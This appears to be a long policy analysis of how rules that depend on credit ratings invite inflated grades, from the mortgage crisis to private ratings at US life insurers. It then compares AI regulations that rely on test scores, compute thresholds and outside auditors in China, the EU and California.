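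Investors' own neglect is also hard to isolate, because a pension fund that never checked the ratings and a bank that knew they were inflated would both buy the same AAA tranche. Efing (2013) points out that banks had reason to know better, since at least three were always among the five largest issuers of mortgage securities from 2000 to 2006. Yet several of those banks kept large amounts of AAA CDO debt and lost heavily on it, which suggests that many of their managers believed the ratings or did not expect to bear the losses themselves. US courts had already dismissed negligence claims against the agencies on the grounds that it was unreasonable for an investor to rely on a rating, as Levich and colleagues noted in 2002.

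### The official inquiries

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in January 2011 and split along party lines. Its six Democratic appointees concluded that the crisis had been avoidable and called the rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". They blamed flawed models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share and a lack of oversight. They mentioned capital standards as one reason investors used ratings, but did not treat the standards as a main cause.

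Three of the four Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble. They pointed out that countries with quite different financial rules also had housing booms and bank failures. Their ten causes included mistaken ratings and buyers who had not done their own checks. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed US housing policy for encouraging loans to weak borrowers. His account does not easily explain why the agencies also accepted thinner cushions for commercial mortgages, to which no such policy applied.

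The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by Democrat Carl Levin and Republican Tom Coburn, published its findings in April 2011. Drawing on internal emails from Moody's and S&P, it concluded that competition for fees had led both agencies to inflate ratings. It reported that over 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 had since fallen to junk, and it regarded the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 as the most immediate trigger of the crisis. The downgrades were not the underlying cause, though, because borrowers would still have defaulted if the agencies had left the ratings alone, and investors would have found out a little later.

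### How much the dependence on ratings explains

The use of ratings in capital rules helps explain why regulated institutions held so much mortgage-backed debt with so little capital, but it explains little about why the mortgages failed. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz estimated that Citigroup had about 10% of its portfolio in highly rated tranches and CDOs, and equity equal to about 6% of the portfolio. A 60% loss on those holdings would have wiped out the equity.

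Better risk weights alone would not have covered such losses. The Recourse Rule required $160 million of capital against $10 billion of AAA CDO tranches. A flat 8% requirement would have raised that to $800 million, still far less than the $6.5 billion lost in a 65% write-down. The higher requirement would have helped mainly by making the tranches less attractive to buy.

European banks' purchases of AAA debt are the hardest to blame on the capital rules. Before 2007, the banks bought large amounts of it even though Basel I generally gave them no reason to prefer AAA tranches to BBB ones. Some may have been preparing for Basel II. Many also held the debt through separate companies that borrowed by selling short-term commercial paper. A bank that promised to lend to such a company if the paper stopped selling needed only about a tenth of the capital it would have needed to own the assets directly,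 as Efing explains. That loophole did not depend on the assets' ratings, but the commercial paper needed a top rating before American money market funds could readily buy it.

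## Private ratings at US life insurers, 2018 to 2026

US life insurers offer a cleaner test than the mortgage boom of how investors respond to rules that use ratings. They must report every bond they own and how it got its grade, and in 2021 their regulators changed the capital charges for most ratings at once.

### From a rating to a capital charge

The states regulate American insurers, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) coordinates the states' rules. A life insurer multiplies each bond's value in its accounts by a percentage that depends on the bond's NAIC designation, the regulators' own grade. The result is one input to the insurer's minimum capital requirement.

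The NAIC's Securities Valuation Office can analyse a bond and choose its designation itself, but since 2004 a rating from a recognised agency has usually translated into a designation automatically. About 80% of insurers' fixed-income securities use this automatic route, according to SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026) reports that the route covered more than 152,000 securities in 2024.

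A private letter rating counts the same way, although only the party that pays for it and selected investors can see it. Insurers that use private ratings say they want to keep sensitive information confidential.

Life insurers held $46 billion of privately rated bonds in 2018 and $481 billion in 2025, an increase from 1.5% to 12.2% of their bond portfolios. These figures come from *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), a study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, according to the summary in Swedroe's *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*. The share is much higher at some insurers that belong to private equity firms. It is 36% at Blackstone's Everlake and 24% at Apollo's Athene, according to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*

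Three smaller agencies, KBRA, DBRS Morningstar and Egan-Jones, supply about 86% of these ratings. Institutional Investor reports, citing the International Monetary Fund, that in the wider market S&P, Moody's and Fitch rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised firms rose from about 2,000 to 7,000.

### Six categories become twenty

The old rules had only six categories, which encouraged insurers to reach for yield by buying the riskiest bonds in each. The new rules have twenty, with a separate charge for almost every notch. These are some of the changes, in capital per $100 million of bonds:

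| Rating | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $0.39m | $0.16m |
| A- | $0.39m | $1.02m |
| BB+ | $4.46m | $3.15m |
| BB- | $4.46m | $6.02m |

The reform reduced the largest cliff effects. A downgrade from BBB- to BB+ used to add $3.2 million to the requirement, which is more than the total charge for a BB+ bond today. But the reform also made small rating differences valuable almost everywhere on the scale. Raising a bond from A- to AAA used to save an insurer nothing and now saves $860,000, while raising one from BB- to BB+ saves $2.87 million.

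The NAIC disclosed the structure of the new charges in 2017, and they took effect at the end of 2021. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, treat the reform as a natural experiment. They calculated how much the new charges would have added to each insurer's capital requirement for the bonds it held at the end of 2017. Among insurers with at least $1 billion of assets, the increase averaged 0.17% of the bonds' value for the least affected tenth and 0.37% for the most affected tenth. Drexler and Polacek call the insurers with smaller increases winners and those with larger increases losers.

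Among large insurers, the losers bought more privately rated bonds than the winners, whereas about equal use would have been expected if insurers wanted private ratings only for confidentiality. The difference was already visible in 2018 and peaked in 2021, when each extra percentage point on an insurer's charge was associated with about 11 percentage points more of its assets in privately rated bonds. The most and least affected groups were only 0.2 points apart, which implies a difference between them of about 2.2% of assets. Small insurers showed no significant effect.

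The insurers that lost from the reform had already been buying the riskiest bonds in each category, so they might have turned to private ratings anyway. But *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that the more exposed insurers were following a different trend before the reform. Afterward, these insurers bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they had little spare capital. Some of these bonds had been publicly issued, and the insurers did not buy more privately placed bonds with public ratings, so they were probably seeking private ratings rather than private debt itself.

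The two papers disagree about what happened next. Drexler and Polacek found that the difference between winners and losers had disappeared by 2025, and they attribute this partly to stricter disclosure rules. But total holdings of privately rated bonds were still growing, so the winners may simply have caught up. Gschossmann and colleagues, who mainly compare each insurer's share of privately rated bonds, found an effect that kept growing after the reform.

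The reform explains only part of the growth. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2024 it had created $33.3 billion of extra demand for privately placed, privately rated debt, equal to about 8% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers then held. Much of the rest probably reflects the general expansion of private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds and insurers instead of by banks or the public bond market.

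The reform also had some of its intended effect. A study by Weinlich, cited by Gschossmann and colleagues, found that the finer charges reduced reaching for yield in public bonds. The more exposed insurers made their portfolios safer on paper, but about half of that improvement disappears after correcting for inflated private ratings. Gschossmann and colleagues estimated the inflation by comparing bonds of the same company at the same time. After adjusting for differences in the bonds' terms, they found that capital charges were about 1.9 percentage points lower on the privately rated bonds, or $1.9 million per $100 million held.

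### Default risk and illiquidity

Drexler and Polacek also tested whether privately rated bonds were riskier than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Among bonds that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025, the extra yield over US Treasury bonds was 1.26 percentage points higher for privately rated bonds than for publicly rated ones, after adjustment for purchase date, maturity, seniority and other features. Among publicly rated bonds, the gap between A- and BBB- was about 1.2 points. Investors therefore priced the average privately rated bond as if it were about three notches worse than its rating.

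The average varied widely by type of bond. Publicly issued company bonds with private ratings paid 2.22 points more than similar bonds with public ratings. For privately placed company bonds, the most common type of privately rated bond in the sample, the gap was only 0.59 points.

To separate default risk from illiquidity, which can also raise a bond's yield, Drexler and Polacek first looked at defaults, counting a bond as in default if an insurer reported it in the NAIC's lowest category, equivalent to a rating of CC or below. These are the results for bonds bought from 2020 to 2024:

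| Bonds | Private ratings: defaults | Private ratings: yearly rate | Public ratings: defaults | Public ratings: yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 34 | 0.43% | 53 | 0.09% |
| Speculative | 30 | 0.80% | 119 | 0.87% |

After adjusting for rating and other features, Drexler and Polacek find that privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default, which they equate to about one notch of rating inflation, though the result was only weakly significant. They also split the sample at BBB+. The gap was 1.3 points in the safer half, which they equate to three notches, and there was no gap in the riskier half.

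The conversion into notches is rough. In the S&P figures that Drexler and Polacek use, the three-year default rate rises by only one percentage point across five notches, from 0.16% at A+ to 1.17% at BBB-. By that standard, a gap of 1.3 points corresponds to more than three notches. But the gap also depends on a small number of defaults, and a few more or fewer could change it considerably.

The gap nearly vanished when Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with the same spread over Treasuries instead of the same rating. Buyers had apparently noticed the extra default risk and demanded a higher yield for it. An insurer could therefore earn the return of a BBB- bond while holding only the capital required for an A- bond.

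This also helps explain why private ratings can be lenient even when the investor pays for them. Earlier studies found that investors who pay for ratings tend to get stricter ones than issuers do, but those investors wanted help choosing bonds. An insurer that can already judge the risk from the yield may want a rating mainly to reduce its capital requirement.

Drexler and Polacek then measured illiquidity using about 160,000 sales by life insurers. Buyers demanded a yield 0.11 percentage points higher on a privately rated bond than on a comparable publicly rated one, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was 0.36 points wider, or 0.47 points in total, when the sale included all the bonds from one issue that life insurers owned.

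Of the extra 1.26 points, one notch of default risk, measured by the gap between BBB and BBB- bonds, accounts for about 0.57. Illiquidity accounts for up to 0.47, leaving about 0.22 unexplained. For a sale of a tenth of the industry's holding, however, illiquidity would account for only about 0.15 points. Drexler and Polacek think their estimate may be too low, because insurers that need cash tend to sell their most liquid bonds first.

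A rating measures only credit risk, not how hard a bond is to sell, so attributing the whole yield gap to inflated ratings would exaggerate the inflation. But illiquidity matters if insurers have to sell. *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (Harris and Healy, 2025) reports that the Bank for International Settlements warned in October 2025 that private ratings at US insurers may have been systematically inflated and that the risk of fire sales was growing. Ellul and colleagues studied forced sales after downgrades of publicly rated bonds, which are easier to sell than privately rated ones.

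### Losses at the same grade

Li, Oh and Ricciardi studied impairments in the filings of 650 life insurers from 2018 to 2025. An insurer must record an impairment when it concludes that a credit loss on a bond is no longer temporary, and auditors review these impairments. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be impaired within a year as publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Impairments were still uncommon. The Royal Gazette gives the loss rates as below 1%, in relatively good years for borrowers.

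Losses on privately rated bonds were also larger, yet agencies downgraded these bonds less often. Swedroe reports that their chance of a downgrade within a year was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 3.5%. Slow downgrades help insurers by postponing the increase in required capital.

Privately rated companies may differ from publicly rated ones in ways that a grade does not reflect, so Li, Oh and Ricciardi also compared bonds from the same issuer. The gap was larger in this comparison, but mainly among speculative bonds, where impairment rates were 4 to 7 percentage points higher for privately rated bonds.

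Li, Oh and Ricciardi also studied bonds that had a private rating at one insurer and a public rating at another. The private ratings of these bonds were as accurate as the public ones. The researchers conclude that public scrutiny keeps agencies honest. But in any year only 1.7% to 3.4% of privately rated bonds also had a public rating, and these may have been unusually easy to analyse.

Insurers seem to consider leniency when choosing who grades a bond. When bonds moved from the NAIC's own assessment to a private rating, their grades rose more than four times as often as they fell, whereas rises and falls were about equally common in moves to a public rating. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reports that NAIC staff had found a similar difference in 2024, with private ratings of 109 securities averaging 2.74 notches above the grades from the NAIC's own office.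 The NAIC withdrew the staff report in May 2025 after a dispute among rating agencies, as Gschossmann and colleagues note.

From the impairments, Li, Oh and Ricciardi calculate that private ratings are 2.5 to 3.3 notches too high. They also calculate that if every private rating had been two notches lower, insurers would have needed $4.5 billion more capital in an average year between 2021 and 2025. Swedroe's five-year total of $22.6 billion is misleading, because extra capital raised in one year can still be used to meet the requirement in the next.

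### KBRA's reply

In June 2026 KBRA, one of the main suppliers of private ratings, published a reply by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). Issuers and insurers pay KBRA for its ratings, so it has a direct interest in the dispute.

Cox and colleagues object that an impairment is an accounting decision rather than a default. A bond can default without being impaired in the same period, and the main test counts all write-downs equally, whatever their size. These limitations are real, although Li, Oh and Ricciardi also found that impairments of privately rated bonds were more severe. Impairments are also a better test of ratings than downgrades in one respect, because the agency being tested does not decide when they happen.

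The objection to the capital estimate is stronger. Cox and colleagues point out that the clearest evidence of inflation comes from speculative bonds, which make up only about 10% of privately rated holdings. But Li, Oh and Ricciardi applied the two-notch reduction to all the privately rated holdings. The data also do not identify which agency supplied each rating, so they cannot show whether the problem is general or limited to a few lenient agencies.

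Cox and colleagues argue that the estimate is small even if it is right. They use a figure of about $4 billion, roughly 0.5% of the industry's $753 billion of capital. It would lower the industry's risk-based capital ratio, which compares capital with a regulatory minimum, from 868% to 830%.

That comparison shows that inflated ratings alone are unlikely to threaten the whole industry, but particular insurers may be more exposed. Everlake's share of privately rated assets is about three times the average, so the same error would matter about three times as much there if its bonds were otherwise typical. The estimate also covers only the missing capital, not how much insurers could lose on these bonds in a recession.

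### Disagreement about investment-grade bonds

Drexler and Polacek found extra defaults only in the safer half of their sample, whereas Li, Oh and Ricciardi found the largest gap among speculative bonds. About nine-tenths of privately rated holdings are investment grade, so if only speculative ratings are inflated, a two-notch correction for the whole market is much too broad.

The studies may disagree partly because they measure failure differently. Drexler and Polacek rely on the NAIC designation, which for a privately rated bond normally comes from the private rating. If agencies are slow to downgrade these bonds, some failures will be missing from the count. The studies also cover different bonds. Drexler and Polacek's default test counts each bond once, when insurers first bought it between 2020 and 2024, while Li, Oh and Ricciardi follow insurers' holdings from 2018 to 2025.

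Cox and colleagues wrote in June that there was no observable evidence of inflation in investment-grade ratings, the larger part of the market. Drexler and Polacek's September paper provides some evidence, but it includes only 34 defaults among privately rated investment-grade bonds. Inflation in speculative-grade ratings is also uncertain, because the two studies reach opposite results on it.

### The regulators' response

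The NAIC had stopped relying on agency ratings for mortgage securities in 2009 and 2010. For private ratings, it has kept the agencies' grades and asked for more evidence. Drexler and Polacek describe three steps:

| Effective | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Filings for the end of 2019 | Proof of a rating for each newer privately rated bond, with an update at least once a year |
| January 2022, with penalties from 2024 | A report explaining the agency's reasons |
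| January 2026 | Regulators and NAIC staff may contest a rating they consider unreasonable |

If the report is missing, the bond receives a designation equivalent to CCC, which requires $23.8 million of capital per $100 million held.

When contesting a rating, the NAIC can compare the bond with similar ones that other agencies have rated. It can also check whether the bond yields more than others with the same designation. Drexler and Polacek's results suggest that a higher yield is a useful warning sign, because yields predicted defaults better than private ratings did. But a higher yield may only mean that the bond is hard to sell.

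The NAIC also needs enough staff to use the new power. According to Swedroe, the volume of privately rated securities that its valuation office must review has grown more than tenfold since 2018, while the number of analysts has barely changed. Reviews unfinished at year-end rose from about 800 to more than 2,000. A breach of the NAIC's designation system in June 2026 added to the difficulties, and the NAIC extended its deadlines for private ratings (Recamara, 2026, *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach*).

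Contesting ratings one at a time may not reveal that an agency is generally lenient. The NAIC therefore hired the accounting firm PwC in 2025 to help design a framework for assessing the agencies. Under the October 2026 draft that Mayer Brown describes, the NAIC would examine where insurers depend most on an agency's ratings, compare the ratings with past results and review individual ratings and methods. It could put an agency with minor problems on a watchlist. Agencies that the NAIC already recognised would keep provisional acceptance for 36 months if they met its existing criteria, supplied data and had no seriously adverse findings in their latest regulatory examination.

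Insurers, rating agencies and others sent about 90 pages of objections to an earlier draft (Hilton, 2026, *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan*). Some argued that Congress had given only the SEC authority to regulate rating agencies. The NAIC replied that it was only deciding how to use ratings in its own rules and would not tell agencies how to produce them. In a white paper, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warned more generally that overly cautious rules could keep insurers from making useful investments without making the insurers safer.

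The NAIC's Financial Condition Committee adopted the framework on 17 November 2026, but its published summary gave no effective date, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). A separate proposal would require insurers to disclose how much of their privately rated holdings depends on each agency, possibly from the end of 2027. If the NAIC adopts it, researchers could begin to test whether insurers that rely on particular agencies suffer more losses at the same grade.

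## Which AI rules depend on a score, a threshold or an outside assessor

The NAIC is trying to supervise graders whose grades already have legal force. Most AI regulators have not yet given outside grades that force. As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a general-purpose AI model to pass a private evaluator's assessment before release. China sets pass rates for AI services but lets companies test their own models.

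Existing AI rules use assessments in four ways:

| Kind of rule | Main example | Who produces the result | What the result changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score as a condition of release | China's requirements for generative AI services | The company, with review by officials | Whether the company can register its service |
| Measured quantity that triggers duties | Computing thresholds in the EU and US states | The developer | Which safety and reporting duties apply |
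| Outside assessment with a legal benefit | California's SB 813, EU conformity assessment | An auditor or certification body | Evidence in a lawsuit (California), access to the market (EU) |
| Company's own commitment | Capability thresholds in safety frameworks | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Which safeguards the developer applies |

A credit rating rule combines a private grader, an applicant who can choose that grader, and a cutoff with legal consequences. Among the AI rules, only some of the EU's outside conformity checks have all three features, and the EU has postponed those checks until at least December 2027.

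### China's pass rates

China's *Interim Measures* of 2023 require companies to assess the safety of public AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, and to file details with the authorities. TC260, a national standards committee, then set out what the assessment should contain in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), and told companies to submit a report of the assessment when they filed.

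The current figures are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April 2025. It took effect that November. The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breach of copyright and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A company builds three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each:

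| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

People check one sample of answers for safety and software checks another, and at least 90% of the answers in each sample must pass. One refusal test uses questions that the model should refuse and the other uses questions it should answer, so a model that refused everything would do perfectly on the first and fail the second. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a company can't pass simply by making its model avoid sensitive topics. The company must update all three question banks at least once a month.

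A service needs at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 to comply, so one with 899 fails, although the difference could easily be luck. Suppose a model would answer 89% of a 2,000-question bank acceptably. A random sample of 1,000 questions would still give a score of 90% or more about 9% of the time. If the company could draw five samples and report the best, its chance of passing would be about 37%.

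The standard is formally voluntary, and a vendor's listing, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), classes it as "recommended". It gains practical force from the filing procedure it is meant to support. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also testing models' answers themselves. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and had passed on the second attempt after months of adjustments.

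The 2024 document also told companies that built services on someone else's foundation model (a general model that others can adapt) to use one already filed with the authorities. This made filing more valuable, because a developer with a filed model could sell it to any of these companies.

Like a credit rating rule, China's pass rates attach a large commercial benefit to meeting a cutoff. But a company that tests its own model doesn't need to look for a lenient grader. In that respect, the pass rates are closer to the part of Basel II that let banks estimate risk with their own models if the supervisor approved. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard, so some applicants also helped set the cutoff.

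It is hard to know how strictly officials apply these rules. In the introduction to its English translation of the standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Computing thresholds

Western laws identify the most powerful models first by the amount of computing used to train them, counted in arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

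California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, sets its computing threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Any developer above it must publish certain information about its models and report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

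Thresholds like these give some developers a reason to train less. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations then takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A developer planning to use 5% more could cut the run to just below the threshold and save $0.7 million on chips. If the extra legal duties would have cost $3 million, the cut saves $3.7 million in total, so it is worthwhile unless the lost training was worth more than that to the developer. A developer planning to use three times the threshold would have to give up two-thirds of its training, which would probably cost far more than complying. As in the model of bunching, only developers near the threshold have much reason to change their plans, although here they benefit from being below it.

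There is no public evidence that any developer has done this. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, so the threshold did not stop the leading developers. It might still have influenced a few smaller ones. Testing for bunching would require accurate figures for the computation used to train many models, and developers often keep those figures secret. If outside estimates are wrong by a factor of two, they would not reveal a cluster of models just below the threshold.

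The EU also softened the cliff effect of its computing threshold. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that has comparable capabilities or impact. The Act counts the computing used to fine-tune a model and to generate artificial training data, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. California's cutoff is more rigid, because a model trained with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations is outside the law however capable it is.

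A computing threshold measures what went into a model rather than how safe the result is, so it is not a grade. It involves no one's opinion, so developers can't shop for a favorable assessor and no grader can become lenient. But better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a fixed threshold then misses models that it would once have caught. In the EU and California, the threshold determines which developers must examine their models more closely, whereas a bank's capital requirement follows directly from the rating.

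### California's auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI auditing laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates who may sell certain audits, and SB 813 creates an official status for auditors with expertise in AI risk.

Under AB 1405, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a state register may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. This means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. A registered auditor may not:

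- audit a company if a financial, business or employment connection would reasonably be expected to impair its independence (a reasonable fee for the audit does not count)
- audit its own earlier work
- assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the past 12 months

People conducting an audit may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final law has no waiting period. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. The state can remove other auditors from the register for breaking the law, after giving them a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

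SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above this. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organisations" that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. When the agency sets its criteria, it must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. If the agency approves several organisations with different methods, a developer could choose the one whose tests best suit its model, much as the arranger of a CDO could choose between rating agencies with different assumptions.

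The agency originally had until January 2028 to publish the criteria. On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that moved the deadline to 1 May 2027 and called for key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, 2026). The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

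Developers do not have to use any of these organisations. SB 813 expressly says that it does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying an AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the arrangement voluntary.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

The first versions of SB 813 offered developers a much larger reward. As it stood in March 2025, the bill would have let private organisations chosen by California's attorney general certify AI systems. Anyone sued for injury or property damage caused by a certified system would have had a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) called this "near total immunity".

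The committee gave the example of a company that runs self-driving cars with certified software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for clients could start a "race to the bottom". The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

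Sen. Jerry McNerney agreed to weaken the legal protection that his California bill, SB 813, would have given developers of certified AI systems. As the bill stood in May 2025, courts would have presumed that these developers had taken reasonable care unless evidence showed otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill stalled that year, and legislators later removed the presumption, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A version that passed the Senate still included voluntary certification, which the certifier could withdraw at any time, according to McNerney's office. The final law does not provide for certifying AI systems. It says only that in a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

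To see how much the reward shrank, suppose a developer expects to lose an average of $10 million a year in negligence cases. Suppose also that the presumption would defeat 40% of these claims and that an audit used as ordinary evidence defeats 10%:

| Version | Effect in a negligence case | Value to the developer each year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence | $10m |
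| May 2025 | Court presumes reasonable care unless evidence overturns it | $4m |
| September 2026 | Audit is relevant evidence | $1m |

The percentages are invented, but the order would be the same with any plausible figures. The March version would have created something very close to Partnoy's regulatory licence. A certificate would have been worth $10 million a year to this developer even if everyone knew the certifier was careless.

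The value of the final provision may be even lower than the table suggests. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 bill, pointed out that a company could already argue in court that it had met good safety standards, so the new wording may add little to existing law. The wording also refers only to the audit having taken place, so a developer can mention its audit in court without having passed it. But a highly critical audit would hardly help the developer's case, which gives developers some reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

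The argument for a larger reward is that a voluntary scheme needs one to attract developers. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman described the idea to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) as a bargain in which companies accept a heightened standard of care in return for some protection from liability. Without that protection, careful developers may volunteer while careless ones stay away. But a reward large enough to attract reluctant developers also gives them a good reason to look for a lenient certifier. California has avoided this problem for now, but risks attracting few developers.

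### The EU's outside conformity checks

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must show through a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

Providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. Outside checks apply mainly in two areas. A provider of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied official technical standards covering the requirements. AI in products already covered by EU safety laws goes through the product's existing procedure, which for many medical devices includes an outside assessment.

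National authorities approve the outside assessors, called notified bodies, which are often private companies. A provider can generally choose any notified body qualified for its type of system, and it pays for the assessment. If the system fails, the provider cannot legally sell it in the EU. These checks are therefore the closest match to a credit rating rule. They have a stronger legal effect than most such rules, since a bank could usually still buy a poorly rated bond if it held enough capital.

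For biometric systems, the Act includes two protections against shopping among assessors. A provider applying to a notified body must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another one. Notified bodies must also tell each other about approvals they have refused or withdrawn. These rules would make hiding a bad result much harder than it was for bond issuers before 2008, but they do not stop a provider from finding out informally which body is most lenient before it applies.

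No one can yet say how well this works, because the requirements have been postponed. Those for the listed uses were due to apply in August 2026 and those for products in August 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Chatbots and other general-purpose models do not need a notified body's approval merely because they exceed the computing threshold.

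### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Leading AI developers also publish frameworks for handling models that become capable of causing serious harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before it releases such a model. At the higher "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

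The developer gains from a low score on these tests, because a high score means more safeguards and perhaps a delay. An evaluator can therefore be lenient by running a weak test that misses what the model can do.

Developers do not always seek the least burdensome result. In May 2025 Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule that out. A developer may act this way out of concern about the danger or to protect its reputation, but competition can weaken either motive. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

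SB 53 gives these commitments some legal force. A developer above the computing and revenue cutoffs must comply with its published framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under a credit rating rule, by contrast, a bank can't move the line between A- and BBB+ when a bond it holds is about to fall below it.

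The Carnegie report describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting government bodies verify the companies' claims. This is reasonable when regulators do not yet know which tests are useful, since a mandatory test chosen too early might measure the wrong thing for years. It also means two developers can reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models without either breaking its own rules.

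### Proposals that would let an assessment block a release

California may soon go further. In November 2026, a panel of four experts appointed by Newsom recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under its proposal, the state would license the testers and could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills based on the recommendations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

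The effect of those bills would depend on what follows from a test result. If a developer only had to undergo testing, the state would learn of a bad result, but the release could still go ahead. If the developer needed a pass and could choose which licensed organisation tested its model, California would have created the AI equivalent of a rule based on credit ratings. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning testers instead of letting developers choose them.

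The emergency power would work differently again, because officials would decide after something had gone wrong. It revives part of the idea behind SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a federal testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could not deploy such a model without taking part and handing over the information the Department of Energy requested. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill would not set a pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in the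 tests. But the department would have to propose to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing.

Under that bill, the government would assign the grades, as CMS does for Medicare Advantage, so developers could dispute a result but not shop for a better one.

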